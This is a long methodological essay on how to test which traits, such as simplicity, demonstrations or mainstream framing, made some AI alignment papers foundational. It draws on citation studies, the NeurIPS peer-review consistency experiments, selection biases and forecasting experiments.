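odds ratio = pairs where only the foundational paper has it / pairs where only the forgotten paper has it

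Suppose there are 30 matched pairs, each with one foundational and one forgotten paper. Both papers have a demonstration in 12 pairs, and neither does in 6. Only the foundational paper has one in 9 pairs, and only the forgotten paper has one in 3. Matching makes the comparison fairer but leaves less data, because the odds ratio of 9/3 = 3 depends only on the 12 pairs in which the papers differ. If the trait made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 9 to 3 would occur about 15% of the time.

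Comparing papers by the same author also controls for qualities that are hard to score, such as research taste. Dario Amodei co-wrote *Concrete Problems*, the RLHF paper and the debate paper within two years. They score 0, 2 and 1 for demonstration, and all three became influential. This suggests that Amodei's papers didn't need a strong demonstration, though an unknown author's might have.

Comparing an author's foundational papers with their forgotten ones works only for authors who have both. The comparison also assumes that authors don't save demonstrations for their best ideas. If they do, the papers with demonstrations will be more successful partly because the ideas were better. The papers should also be close together in time, because an author's fame can change quickly.

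To separate resources from ability, *Early-career setback and future career impact* (Wang, Jones and Wang, 2019) compared junior scientists whose applications to the US National Institutes of Health fell just above or just below the funding line. The two groups had similar records beforehand, but the narrow winners received grants averaging $1.3 million over five years. Among those who kept applying for or receiving the agency's grants, the scientists who had narrowly missed did better over the next five years, with 16.1% of their papers reaching the top 5% by citations, compared with 13.3% for the narrow winners.

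Survivorship could explain why scientists who narrowly missed funding later wrote more influential papers than those who narrowly won it, because more of those who missed out had left the system, and those who stayed might have been the most able. Wang and colleagues tested this by removing narrow winners from the data until both groups had lost the same share. They removed winners with many papers but few hits, to raise the remaining winners' average as much as they reasonably could. The gap shrank but did not disappear. Extra money therefore doesn't automatically produce more influential papers, at least for biomedical researchers near a funding line. Access to a laboratory's computers and engineers might matter more in machine learning.

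An investigator could similarly compare alignment papers just above and just below a conference's acceptance line to measure how much acceptance itself adds to a paper's influence. *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review* (2026) reports that the same score can mean different things in different research areas, so the investigator would have to draw the line separately for each area.

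### Timing

RLHF became famous for its use on language models, but an early attempt at this failed. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano recalls that Alec Radford, a colleague at OpenAI, helped him build a prototype in mid-2017. They used LSTMs, an older kind of neural network, because the transformer design behind today's language models had not yet come out. The prototype "didn't look promising enough to scale up".

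Christiano had hoped to finish a language-model version in the first half of 2018 and now says his schedule was about 2.5 times too optimistic. Geoffrey Irving, who joined OpenAI in mid-2017, was more convinced that language models were the right place to test the idea. In 2018 he started a larger team, which built the infrastructure while other OpenAI researchers were developing GPT-2. The team finished its first RLHF project in 2019.

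The basic idea was as simple in the failed prototype as in the later version, and some of the same people worked on both. By the later version, the models had improved and more people were working on it. If OpenAI had stopped after the prototype, the 2017 paper might now be known mainly for teaching a simulated robot to do backflips, and nobody would cite its simplicity as the reason for its success. There was also no paper on the prototype, so a search for forgotten papers wouldn't find it.

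This is one participant's account, written more than five years later, though Christiano had little reason to invent a failure of his own. He doesn't say how the prototype performed, so better models may have mattered less than extra engineering.

Bao, Lu and Li (2026) studied a larger change of this kind in *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*. They followed 5,359 researchers who had published at the machine learning conferences ICML or NeurIPS between 2003 and 2012, before deep learning took over the field. For each year up to 2022, they measured on a scale from 0 to 100 how closely a researcher's new papers resembled their earlier ones.

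After 2012, researchers whose papers were 10 points more similar to their earlier work published about 0.28 more papers a year at these conferences, but their papers ranked about 1.8 percentile points lower by citations. This citation gap was close to zero from 2013 to 2015 and then grew. It was about a fifth smaller when Bao and colleagues compared papers on the same topic from the same year.

Researchers whose earlier work happened to be closer to deep learning published more after the shift to deep learning. An alignment paper could benefit in the same way if its method happened to suit large language models, regardless of its traits.

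Bao and colleagues examined survivorship because researchers who stop publishing at these conferences drop out of the data. The number of researchers with usable data fell from 1,398 in 2012 to 588 in 2015. Some decline was inevitable, since everyone in the cohort had to have published by 2012. Those who left tended to be more junior, with fewer papers and less-cited work, but they had been about as likely as those who stayed to stick to their old topics.

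Bao and colleagues then put the leavers back into the data, assuming their citation ranks would have stayed at their earlier levels. The penalty for 10 points of similarity rose slightly, from 1.77 to 1.93 percentile points. This makes survivorship a less likely explanation, but the adjustment relies on a guess about papers the leavers never published there. The main citation estimate also covers only 2,739 of the 5,359 researchers, partly because measuring similarity requires both earlier and later papers. In a separate comparison of 926 matched pairs of researchers who kept publishing, the citation penalty was about one percentile point and could easily be due to chance.

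Comparing alignment papers' citations year by year would help separate timing from traits. If papers with demonstrations gained more citations than the others within two or three years, something about the demonstrations, or about the laboratories that built them, probably attracted readers early. If the gap appeared only after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and only for methods that work on language models, timing is a better explanation. This check is especially important because the eight-year citation window includes about a year and a half after ChatGPT for a paper from mid-2016, but about three and a half years for one from mid-2018. Ranking papers within their publication year removes most of that difference, but it still favours methods that suited the new models.

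### Luck and early attention

Small differences in early attention can grow into large differences in citations. Suppose two equally good papers compete for citations, and each paper's chance of getting the next citation is proportional to one plus the number it already has. After many citations, every split between the two papers is about equally likely, so half the time one paper will have at least three times as many citations as the other.

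Nobody can rerun the history of alignment research to see how much of it was luck, but sociologists have done something similar with music. For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) set up a website where 14,341 people could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download the ones they liked. Some participants saw only the band and song names, while the rest also saw how many times earlier participants had downloaded each song. The researchers randomly divided the second group into eight "worlds", each with its own download counts starting from zero.

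The researchers used a song's popularity among the people who saw no download counts as a measure of its quality. In all eight worlds, downloads were more unequal than in the group without counts, and the same song could do well in one world and badly in another. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. When they ran the experiment with songs listed in order of popularity instead of in a random grid, success became more unequal and harder to predict.

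The best songs had the least predictable shares of downloads, which matters here because foundational papers come from the top of the distribution. Salganik and colleagues also pointed out that when people copy each other, their choices look more alike, so the features of a hit can seem obvious afterwards. Someone who saw only one world could easily write a convincing explanation of why its top song was bound to succeed.

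In a follow-up, *Leading the Herd Astray*, 12,207 people used a similar site where the researchers had reversed the songs' popularity ranking. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time.

Unlike teenagers choosing songs, researchers choosing what to cite can check whether a method works, which probably limits how far a bad paper can go. But Salganik and colleagues expected social influence to be stronger in real markets than in their song experiment, because critics and advertising also matter there, and talks, courses and reading lists do a lot to promote famous alignment papers.

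Luck unrelated to a trait doesn't make the trait look useful on average, but it easily can in a single history with a dozen foundational papers. One lucky paper can also help others that use the same approach succeed, so several successes may amount to only one piece of evidence. An investigator could imitate the group that saw no download counts by giving masked abstracts to machine learning researchers who don't know the field and asking which papers they would read in full. If they prefer papers with demonstrations, the trait appeals to readers even without fame.

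### The NeurIPS experiments

Peer review has given researchers a rare chance to repeat a decision about the same papers. In 2014, the organizers of NeurIPS sent about a tenth of its submissions to two independent committees. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, who had run the conference, give the results for the 166 papers that completed both reviews:

| | Committee 1 accepts | Committee 1 rejects |
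|---|---|---|
| Committee 2 accepts | 22 | 22 |
| Committee 2 rejects | 21 | 101 |

Each committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. Committees choosing at random would have rejected about three quarters of each other's choices.

The often-quoted figure of 57% for this experiment comes from an early estimate by Eric Price. According to *The NIPS Experiment* (2014), Price estimated that both committees had accepted about 16 papers and that only one of them had accepted another 43. That would make 75 acceptances in total, and 43/75 is 57%. The full table gives 43/87, or 49%. Both figures have a wide margin of error because the sample is small. When NeurIPS repeated the experiment in 2021, the second committee rejected 50.6% of the papers that the first accepted (NeurIPS, 2021).

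Many of these disagreements concerned papers near the line between acceptance and rejection. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) reports that the 2021 committees disagreed about 23% of the papers they both reviewed, but only 16% if the closest calls are counted as agreements.

Cortes and Lawrence traced much of the inconsistency to the reviewers' scores, which they modelled as a sum of three parts:

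score = quality that reviewers agree on + the reviewer's general generosity + the reviewer's own opinion of the paper

After they removed differences in generosity, about half of the variation came from quality that reviewers agreed on and half from individual opinion.

Seven years after the conference, Cortes and Lawrence checked whether the scores had predicted citations. For the 414 accepted papers, the correlation was 0.05, indistinguishable from zero. Reviewers' answers to a separate question about likely impact had a slightly higher correlation, 0.16. The best predictor was reviewers' confidence in their own reviews, at 0.25. Cortes and Lawrence suggest that reviewers feel more confident about clearly written papers, which also attract more citations. If so, this is some evidence that clarity, a quality close to simplicity, helps a paper get cited. But reviewers may also be more confident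 about popular topics, which attract citations for reasons other than clarity.

They also found 680 of the 1,264 rejected papers online. Scores and citations for these papers had a correlation of 0.22, so reviewers seem better at recognizing weak papers than great ones. One rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted papers. The 584 papers they couldn't trace probably include many that authors abandoned, so even this follow-up is missing some of the failures.

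### Selection at publication

Selection partly explains the lack of a correlation among accepted papers. The committees chose papers largely by score, so scores vary less among accepted papers than among all submissions, and a narrower range weakens a correlation. Selection can also create a correlation between two otherwise unrelated traits.

Suppose authors submit 400 papers. Half are simple, half have technical depth, and the two traits are independent. Reviewers accept every paper that has at least one of them.

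| | Submitted | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Simple and deep | 100 | 100 |
| Simple only | 100 | 100 |
| Deep only | 100 | 100 |
| Neither | 100 | 0 |
| Share of simple papers that are deep | 50% | 50% |
| Share of other papers that are deep | 50% | 100% |

If a conference accepts only papers that are simple, deep or both, every accepted paper that isn't simple will be deep. Someone who reads only the proceedings will conclude that simplicity makes papers less deep, even if simple submissions are just as likely as others to be deep. Statisticians call this collider bias, or Berkson's paradox.

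The same selection can make simplicity appear to reduce a paper's chance of success. Suppose that 10% of deep papers and 2% of the others become foundational, and that simplicity makes no difference. Among all 400 submissions, the success rate is 6% for both simple papers and the rest. Among accepted papers, the rate is still 6% for simple papers but 10% for the rest.

Real reviewers are less strict than this, which would weaken the effect. Fame can work the same way as simplicity. If a conference accepts papers that either have famous authors or are unusually good, the accepted papers by unknown authors will be better on average than those by famous ones. Someone who studied only published papers might then underestimate how much fame helps.

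The best protection is to include preprints and rejected papers, as the recommended comparison set does. Matching on venue can bring the problem back, because it compares accepted papers only with other accepted papers. An investigator can match on the kind of venue in a second analysis, but should doubt that a trait is harmful if it looks harmful only in that analysis.

### Participants' accounts and records from the time

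Some researchers might reasonably object that this statistical work is unnecessary. Historians explain single events without a sample of hundreds, and many of the people who took up RLHF or debate can still explain why they did. If an engineer chose a method because it had few parts, simplicity mattered in that decision, regardless of the odds ratio across 300 papers.

This kind of evidence can be strong, but it needs to show more than that someone liked the trait. A useful record identifies a person who had a real choice, the alternatives they considered, and why they rejected them. The record should also be hard to explain if the trait didn't matter.

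Suppose a team adopted a method, and an investigator thinks the method's simplicity and the reputation of the laboratory that developed it are equally likely reasons. A note praising the method's simplicity might be 90% likely if simplicity was the reason, but 60% likely even if reputation was, because engineers prefer to give technical reasons. The note would multiply the odds in favour of simplicity by only 1.5. Now suppose the records show that the team first tried a more complicated method from an equally famous laboratory, then gave up because it couldn't get all the parts to work. If that is 30% likely if simplicity was the reason and 3% likely if reputation was, it multiplies the odds by 10.

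Christiano's post partly meets this standard because it describes the choice between synthetic and human feedback. That description is good evidence of why the 2017 paper had a strong demonstration, but it doesn't show that the demonstration persuaded anyone outside the team. An investigator would need records from readers to show that, such as 2017 messages in which researchers at another laboratory discussed whether to use the method.

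The comments on the same post show how quickly memories can diverge. Oliver Habryka recalled that Christiano had once thought it quite unlikely that RLHF would have as large an effect as it did in ChatGPT. He said he might be misremembering and suggested checking their old comments, since some of the discussion had taken place online. Christiano replied that his position had not changed. Both men knew the subject well and were discussing conversations from the previous few years. Their old comments would be better evidence than either man's memory. Even written accounts can change. Christiano added a footnote to the post long after publishing it, in response to how people read it.

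The 2014 NeurIPS experiment shows the value of recording predictions in advance. Before seeing the results, Cortes predicted that the two committees would disagree about 25% of papers, and Lawrence predicted 20%. The median forecast on a public prediction site was about 30%. The true figure was about 26%, yet many people were surprised by how inconsistent the committees had been, partly because the discussion shifted to a different figure, that half of the accepted papers would have changed with a different committee. Someone who interviewed researchers a few years later might have concluded that nobody had predicted the inconsistency.

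Participants' accounts have their own survivorship bias, because interviewers mostly seek out people behind successful papers. An investigator could also ask chatbot developers whether they considered *Deep TAMER* and why they didn't use it. If they thought it was simple and were impressed by its demonstration, then those traits weren't enough to get it adopted, even when the right readers noticed them.

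## Evidence from other sciences and tests on new papers

Nobody has measured simplicity, demonstrations or mainstream framing across the whole alignment literature. Researchers who study other sciences have measured loosely similar traits in millions of papers, including many with few citations. Their results show how large the effects might be in alignment research.

### Familiar and unusual references

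Uzzi and colleagues (2013) used reference lists to measure how papers combine familiar and unfamiliar work. According to *Creativity in Science and the Link to Cited References* (2018), they analysed nearly 18 million research articles. For each pair of journals that papers cited together in a given year, they calculated

z = (times cited together − average in shuffled data) / standard deviation in shuffled data

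Shuffling the citations at random shows how often each pair would occur by chance, and a negative score means the pair is rarer than that. A paper counts as conventional if its median pair scores above the typical median for its decade, and as novel if its 10th-percentile pair scores below zero. A paper that cites mostly familiar pairs and a few unusual ones is both conventional and novel.

Among articles from the 1990s that were both, 9.11% reached the top 5% by citations over eight years. Ke, Pan and Mao (2025), in *The geography of novel and atypical research*, repeated the analysis on nearly 38 million papers from another database and got 7.85%. Against a base rate of 5%, these figures correspond to likelihood ratios of about 1.9 and 1.6. The association appeared in both databases but was modest, and more than 90% of the papers with this combination missed the top 5%.

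This pattern resembles the usual explanation for *Concrete Problems*, that it presented unfamiliar worries in familiar terms. But the score depends only on which journals a paper cites, not on how it states its problem. Ke and colleagues also left out conference papers, which make up much of what alignment researchers write and cite. Anyone applying the scores to alignment would first have to recalculate them with conference papers and preprints included.

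Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017) measured a paper's novelty by whether it cited pairs of journals that no earlier paper had cited together, giving more weight to pairs from distant fields. In 661,643 articles from 2001, they found that novel papers were less likely than others to be highly cited in the first few years but more likely to end up in the top 1% by citations. Novel papers also tended to appear in less prestigious journals. *International Research Collaboration* (2018) reports that more novel articles were more likely to be either a big hit or ignored.

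The risky firms in Denrell's model behave this way, and an early study of patents found that unusual combinations of technologies had lower average citations but a wider spread. If an unusual framing has the same effect in alignment, a three-year study could make it look like a handicap. An eight-year study would be safer, though the novel papers from 2001 had more than eight years to recover.

### Papers that stand apart from their field

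In *The survival of scientific stylization*, Shu and Pan (2023) compared "stylized" papers with "popularized" ones. They used a neural network to place 58 million papers in a space where similar texts are close together, then measured each paper's average distance from the five most similar papers of the same field and year. A paper is stylized if that distance is above average, and popularized if it is below. The distance does not measure how clearly or attractively a paper is written.

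Stylized papers received about 60% as many citations as popularized ones over five years, and 61% as many over ten. They also tended to go unnoticed for longer, and by 2020 journals took 4.4% longer to process them.

The result suggests that an alignment paper does better when it resembles neighbouring work, which would support mainstream framing. However, a paper with many close neighbours also has more potential citers, which could explain much of the gap. The result also concerns average citations, not great successes.

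None of these studies scored simplicity or presentation.

### Benchmarks for language-model safety

*Benchmark of Benchmarks* is much closer to alignment in subject. It compares 31 papers that introduced safety benchmarks with 382 other papers on the same three topics: prompt injection (hiding instructions in text that a model reads), jailbreaks and hallucination. All appeared between November 2022 and November 2024. The benchmark papers had lower averages on its five measures of influence, including citations (30.6 against 47.8).

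A handful of very successful papers can produce a gap like that. When the researchers compared ranks, which limits the influence of extreme cases, the difference in citations was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.24). The result reversed for GitHub stars. Among papers with public code, a randomly chosen benchmark paper had more stars than a randomly chosen other paper about two-thirds of the time.

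Neither comparison shows whether benchmarks are more or less likely than other papers to become foundational. That would require counting how many papers of each kind reached the top 10%. Only about three of the 31 benchmarks would do so if being a benchmark made no difference.

The comparison group is also a poor substitute for forgotten papers. The researchers took it from four GitHub lists of safety papers, after database searches returned too many irrelevant results. Someone had already judged every paper on those lists worth including, so the results describe only fairly visible work. Both groups had passed this filter, since all 31 benchmark papers were also on the lists.

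A benchmark, which gives other researchers a test to run, is different from a demonstration. *AI Safety Gridworlds* provided both, while many papers on jailbreaks demonstrate an attack without introducing a benchmark. Demonstrations are therefore probably common both in papers with benchmarks and in papers without them, so comparing the two groups can't show what happens to papers that lack a demonstration.

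The findings on code are more relevant. Benchmark papers whose code ran had more citations per day than those with no accessible code (p = 0.004), while tidier code made no detectable difference. This fits the idea that researchers build on things they can use. But the study tested the code after the papers had collected their citations, and the owners of a popular benchmark have more reason to fix its code. Fame may also matter, since citations across the benchmark papers had a correlation of 0.73 with the h-index (a measure of past publications and citations) of the most prominent author. The study did not separate the effect of working code from that of a prominent author.

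### Forecasting papers whose fate is unknown

All the studies so far looked back at papers whose outcomes already existed. An investigator can remove hindsight altogether by making forecasts about papers that nobody has had time to cite:

1. Take every alignment paper that first appeared in a fixed recent period, and fix the criterion for success. The safety papers in the 2026 conference classification are one possible source, though some had been public as preprints for months before the conferences.
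2. Have blinded scorers rate each paper's traits straight away.
3. Turn the scores into probabilities, using what older papers suggest about each trait.
4. Publish the probabilities with a date.
5. Wait, perhaps with a first check after three years and a final one after eight.
6. Compare the forecasts with what happened, and with a forecast that gives every paper the base rate.

Publishing the probabilities could change the outcome, as the false rankings did in the music experiment, if researchers read the papers at the top of the list first. To avoid this, the investigator can publish only a cryptographic hash of the forecast file at the start and release the file itself at the end. The hash is a short code computed from the file, and it would no longer match if anyone altered the forecasts.

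The usual measure of accuracy for such forecasts is the Brier score, the average squared difference between each probability and the outcome:

Brier score = average of (p − o)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the paper became foundational and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 16% scores (0.16 − 1)² = 0.7056 if the paper becomes foundational and 0.16² = 0.0256 if it doesn't.

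Suppose 40 of 100 new papers include a demonstration, and 10 of the 100 will count as foundational. A cautious forecaster gives papers with a demonstration a 16% chance and the others 6%. A bold forecaster, sure that demonstrations matter, gives them 50% and 1%. The table shows how each would do if demonstrations predicted success and if they did not.

| Forecast | 7 of the 40 and 3 of the other 60 succeed | 4 of the 40 and 6 of the other 60 succeed |
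|---|---|---|
| Base rate, 10% for every paper | 0.0900 | 0.0900 |
| Cautious, 16% and 6% | 0.0864 | 0.0924 |
| Bold, 50% and 1% | 0.1295 | 0.1589 |

In the first outcome, the likelihood ratio for a demonstration is 1.9, yet the cautious forecast scores only 4% better than the base rate. The bold forecaster ranked the papers in the same order but scores far worse than someone who knew nothing about them, because 33 of the papers he gave a 50% chance failed. The test therefore penalizes people who exaggerate how much a trait matters, even when they are right about its direction.

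The cautious forecaster's lead is also fragile. If two of the seven successes had come from the other group, the score would have been 0.0904, slightly worse than the base rate. If the pattern in the first outcome held in a larger set, the investigator would need about 600 papers for an 80% chance of showing that the improvement wasn't luck. Researchers probably didn't write that many alignment papers from 2016 to 2018, but they might have in a single recent year.

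To check for confounders, the investigator can make a second comparison, with a forecast based only on the authors' previous citations and their laboratory. If adding the trait scores doesn't improve that forecast, the apparent effect of the demonstrations probably came from who built them.

### Experiments with language models and experts

Five recent experiments come close to this test. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) predicted which of two AI research ideas would perform better on a set of benchmarks. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) did the same for one benchmark at a time. The other three predicted how papers would be received. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained models to pick the more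 cited of two papers. *FAME* (Ding, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) ranked papers by a mixture of citations, GitHub stars and online attention. *LLM4Impact* (Cao, Flicke and colleagues, 2026) predicted citation counts over five years.

| Study | Result | Comparison | Protection against leaked answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | 77% of 1,585 pairs correct | 51.9% for the same model before fine-tuning | At least one idea in each pair appeared after the model's training data ended |
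| Mule and colleagues | 77.1% of 869 pairs correct | 61.1% for GPT-5 | No idea in both the training and test sets, with results and names removed |
| Tong and colleagues | 83.1% of 904 pairs correct | 71.7% for the same model before training | Test papers from 2025, training papers up to 2024, and a further check on papers newer than the model |
| Ding and colleagues | Rank correlation of about 0.5 | Weak and unstable correlations for leading language models | Training only on papers older than those in the test |
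| Cao and colleagues | Prediction error of 0.786 on papers from 2018 to 2020 | 0.844 for the best earlier method | Only information available when each paper appeared |

Wen et al. and Tong et al. showed each pair twice, in both orders, and counted an answer as correct only if the model chose the right paper both times. Under this rule, a model that guessed at random each time would score 25% rather than 50%, and one that always chose the first paper would score zero. A large gain after training may therefore come partly from the model learning to answer consistently.

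Wen and colleagues recruited 25 researchers in language processing to judge 45 pairs of ideas, with five specialists in the relevant area judging each pair. The majority vote was right 48.9% of the time, no better than chance, while the trained system was right 64.4% of the time. With so few pairs, the gap amounts to seven correct answers, so its size is uncertain. The experts often chose wrongly when the more mathematically complex idea failed. If researchers also overrate complexity when they first read alignment papers, the value of a simple idea may become clear only after people have tried it.

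Peer reviewers seem to predict citations better than language models do, at least in some samples. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.568 between human review scores and later citations, compared with 0.380 for the best method using a language model. Among accepted papers alone, the correlation for human scores was 0.430. Cortes and Lawrence found almost no correlation among accepted NeurIPS papers, and an earlier study of ICLR 2020 found a correlation of only 0.17 among papers accepted as posters. How well expert judgement predicts citations seems to vary a lot between conferences and years.

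Ding and colleagues appear to disagree with Tong and colleagues about whether language models can recognize influential work. They tested a version of Tong and colleagues' model and found its performance unstable. The difference probably comes partly from the task. Tong and colleagues trained on pairs in which one paper had significantly more citations than the other, which leaves out close calls. Ding and colleagues ranked every paper in three narrow subfields. A rank correlation of 0.5 corresponds to putting roughly two out of three random pairs in the right order, so even their own method would score below 83% on that measure. Finding the top 10% of alignment papers is more like the ranking task.

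The studies differ in how well they guard against leaks. Mule and colleagues made sure that no idea appeared in both the training set and the main test set, but the two sets covered similar dates, so the model could have been exposed to some of the test ideas before. To address this, they built a separate set of 705 pairs from 2024 onwards. Cao and colleagues argue that language models can't have memorized the citation counts because untrained models predicted them worst. This is weak evidence, because a model can fail to reproduce something it has memorized. *ForeCite* (2025) offers a cleaner check by using a small model released in 2022, before any of the test papers appeared.

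Even the best of these experiments simulated forecasts from a past date instead of making new forecasts and waiting for the outcomes. The outcomes already existed when the researchers designed their methods, so they could have tried several designs and kept the one that worked. *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026) acknowledges this limit in its own results and says that forecasts frozen before the target papers appeared would be stronger evidence.

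Someone who wants to do this for alignment could start with *PreScience* (Ajith, Singh and colleagues, 2026), which provides data on 98,000 AI papers posted between October 2023 and September 2025. It gives each author's publication record and citation count as of the day the paper appeared, so a forecaster can't use later fame by accident. Its scripts can add new papers for any range of dates. One task is to predict a paper's citations in its first 12 months, when the average paper gets fewer than six. That period is too short to identify foundational work but long enough to show that a forecast is badly wrong.

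A model's accuracy doesn't show which traits it relied on. When Tong and colleagues compared papers linked to the same computer science professor and published in the same quarter, training still improved accuracy by at least eight percentage points. The model must therefore have learned something from the titles and abstracts besides who wrote them, perhaps simplicity, a fashionable topic or a confident tone. An investigator could give one model the full abstract and another only scores for those three traits, then measure how much of the first model's gain in accuracy the second one matches.

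### Why a predictor may stop working

Suppose a study finds that papers from 2016 to 2018 were more likely to succeed if they included a demonstration. An author writing in 2027 might still gain nothing from including one, because many other authors have learned to do the same.

Suppose 20 of 100 early papers have a demonstration, and 4 of these 20 reach the top 10%, compared with 6 of the other 80. The likelihood ratio is 2.25, and a paper with a demonstration has a 20% chance of reaching the top 10%, double the base rate. Suppose that years later, 95 of 100 papers have one. Only ten papers can be in the top 10%, so the chance for those 95 can't exceed 10/95, or 10.5%, and a demonstration would barely distinguish a paper from its competitors.

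Imitation can also change what a trait indicates. When a running system took months to build, teams built one mainly for ideas they believed in, so a demonstration was partly a sign of confidence. Mule and colleagues describe language models that now generate hundreds of ideas and run experiments on them. If demonstrations take little work, weak ideas will have them too.

The combination of familiar and unusual references may be a fading predictor. Ke and colleagues found that the share of such papers reaching the top 5% fell from 9.08% for the 1960s to 7.37% for the 2000s, which lowers the likelihood ratio from about 1.9 to 1.5. They suggest that connections to already famous work may increasingly determine which papers become highly cited. The combination remained the rarest of their four categories throughout, so it doesn't seem to have been widely copied.

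Traits that predict citations don't always become less predictive over time. Stylized papers from 1960 received 0.73 times as many citations as popularized ones over five years, but those from 2010 received only 0.58 times as many, so standing apart from the field became a stronger predictor of low citations. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, studied 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences and found that those using AI received 98.7% more citations a year than the rest. Between 1980 and 2025 the share of papers using AI grew about elevenfold in geology and 52-fold in biology, but they kept their citation advantage in every era. Papers using AI were still under 1% of all the papers, which may be too few for imitation to have removed the advantage.

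Hao and colleagues also found that papers using AI collectively covered a range of topics about 4.6% narrower than other papers did, apparently because researchers favored topics with plentiful data. If alignment researchers all chose problems that suit a quick demonstration, they could similarly neglect problems that nobody can yet demonstrate, such as those *Risks from Learned Optimization* described in 2019.

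A field's growth can change how well a predictor works, even without imitation. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields*, examined 106,622 papers from 13 leading AI conferences between 2000 and 2024. Over that time citations came sooner, more ideas came from other disciplines, and the subfields grew less alike. In 2016, an alignment paper written in ordinary machine learning terms could reach a large audience that had heard little about the subject. Hundreds of safety papers now appear at the main conferences each year, so most of a new paper's readers may already accept the problem, in which case that framing helps less.

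Accuracy can fall quickly. Cao and colleagues trained their system on papers from 2005 to 2017. Its error was 0.710 on other papers from those years and 0.786 on papers from 2018 to 2020, even though they had designed it to handle new years and adjust for changing citation rates. Using a rule based on 2016 to forecast alignment papers from 2027 would span a much longer gap, in a field that has changed more. Repeating the forecast with each year's papers and reporting a likelihood ratio for each year would be better, because it would reveal a trait's decline before authors had relied on it for years.
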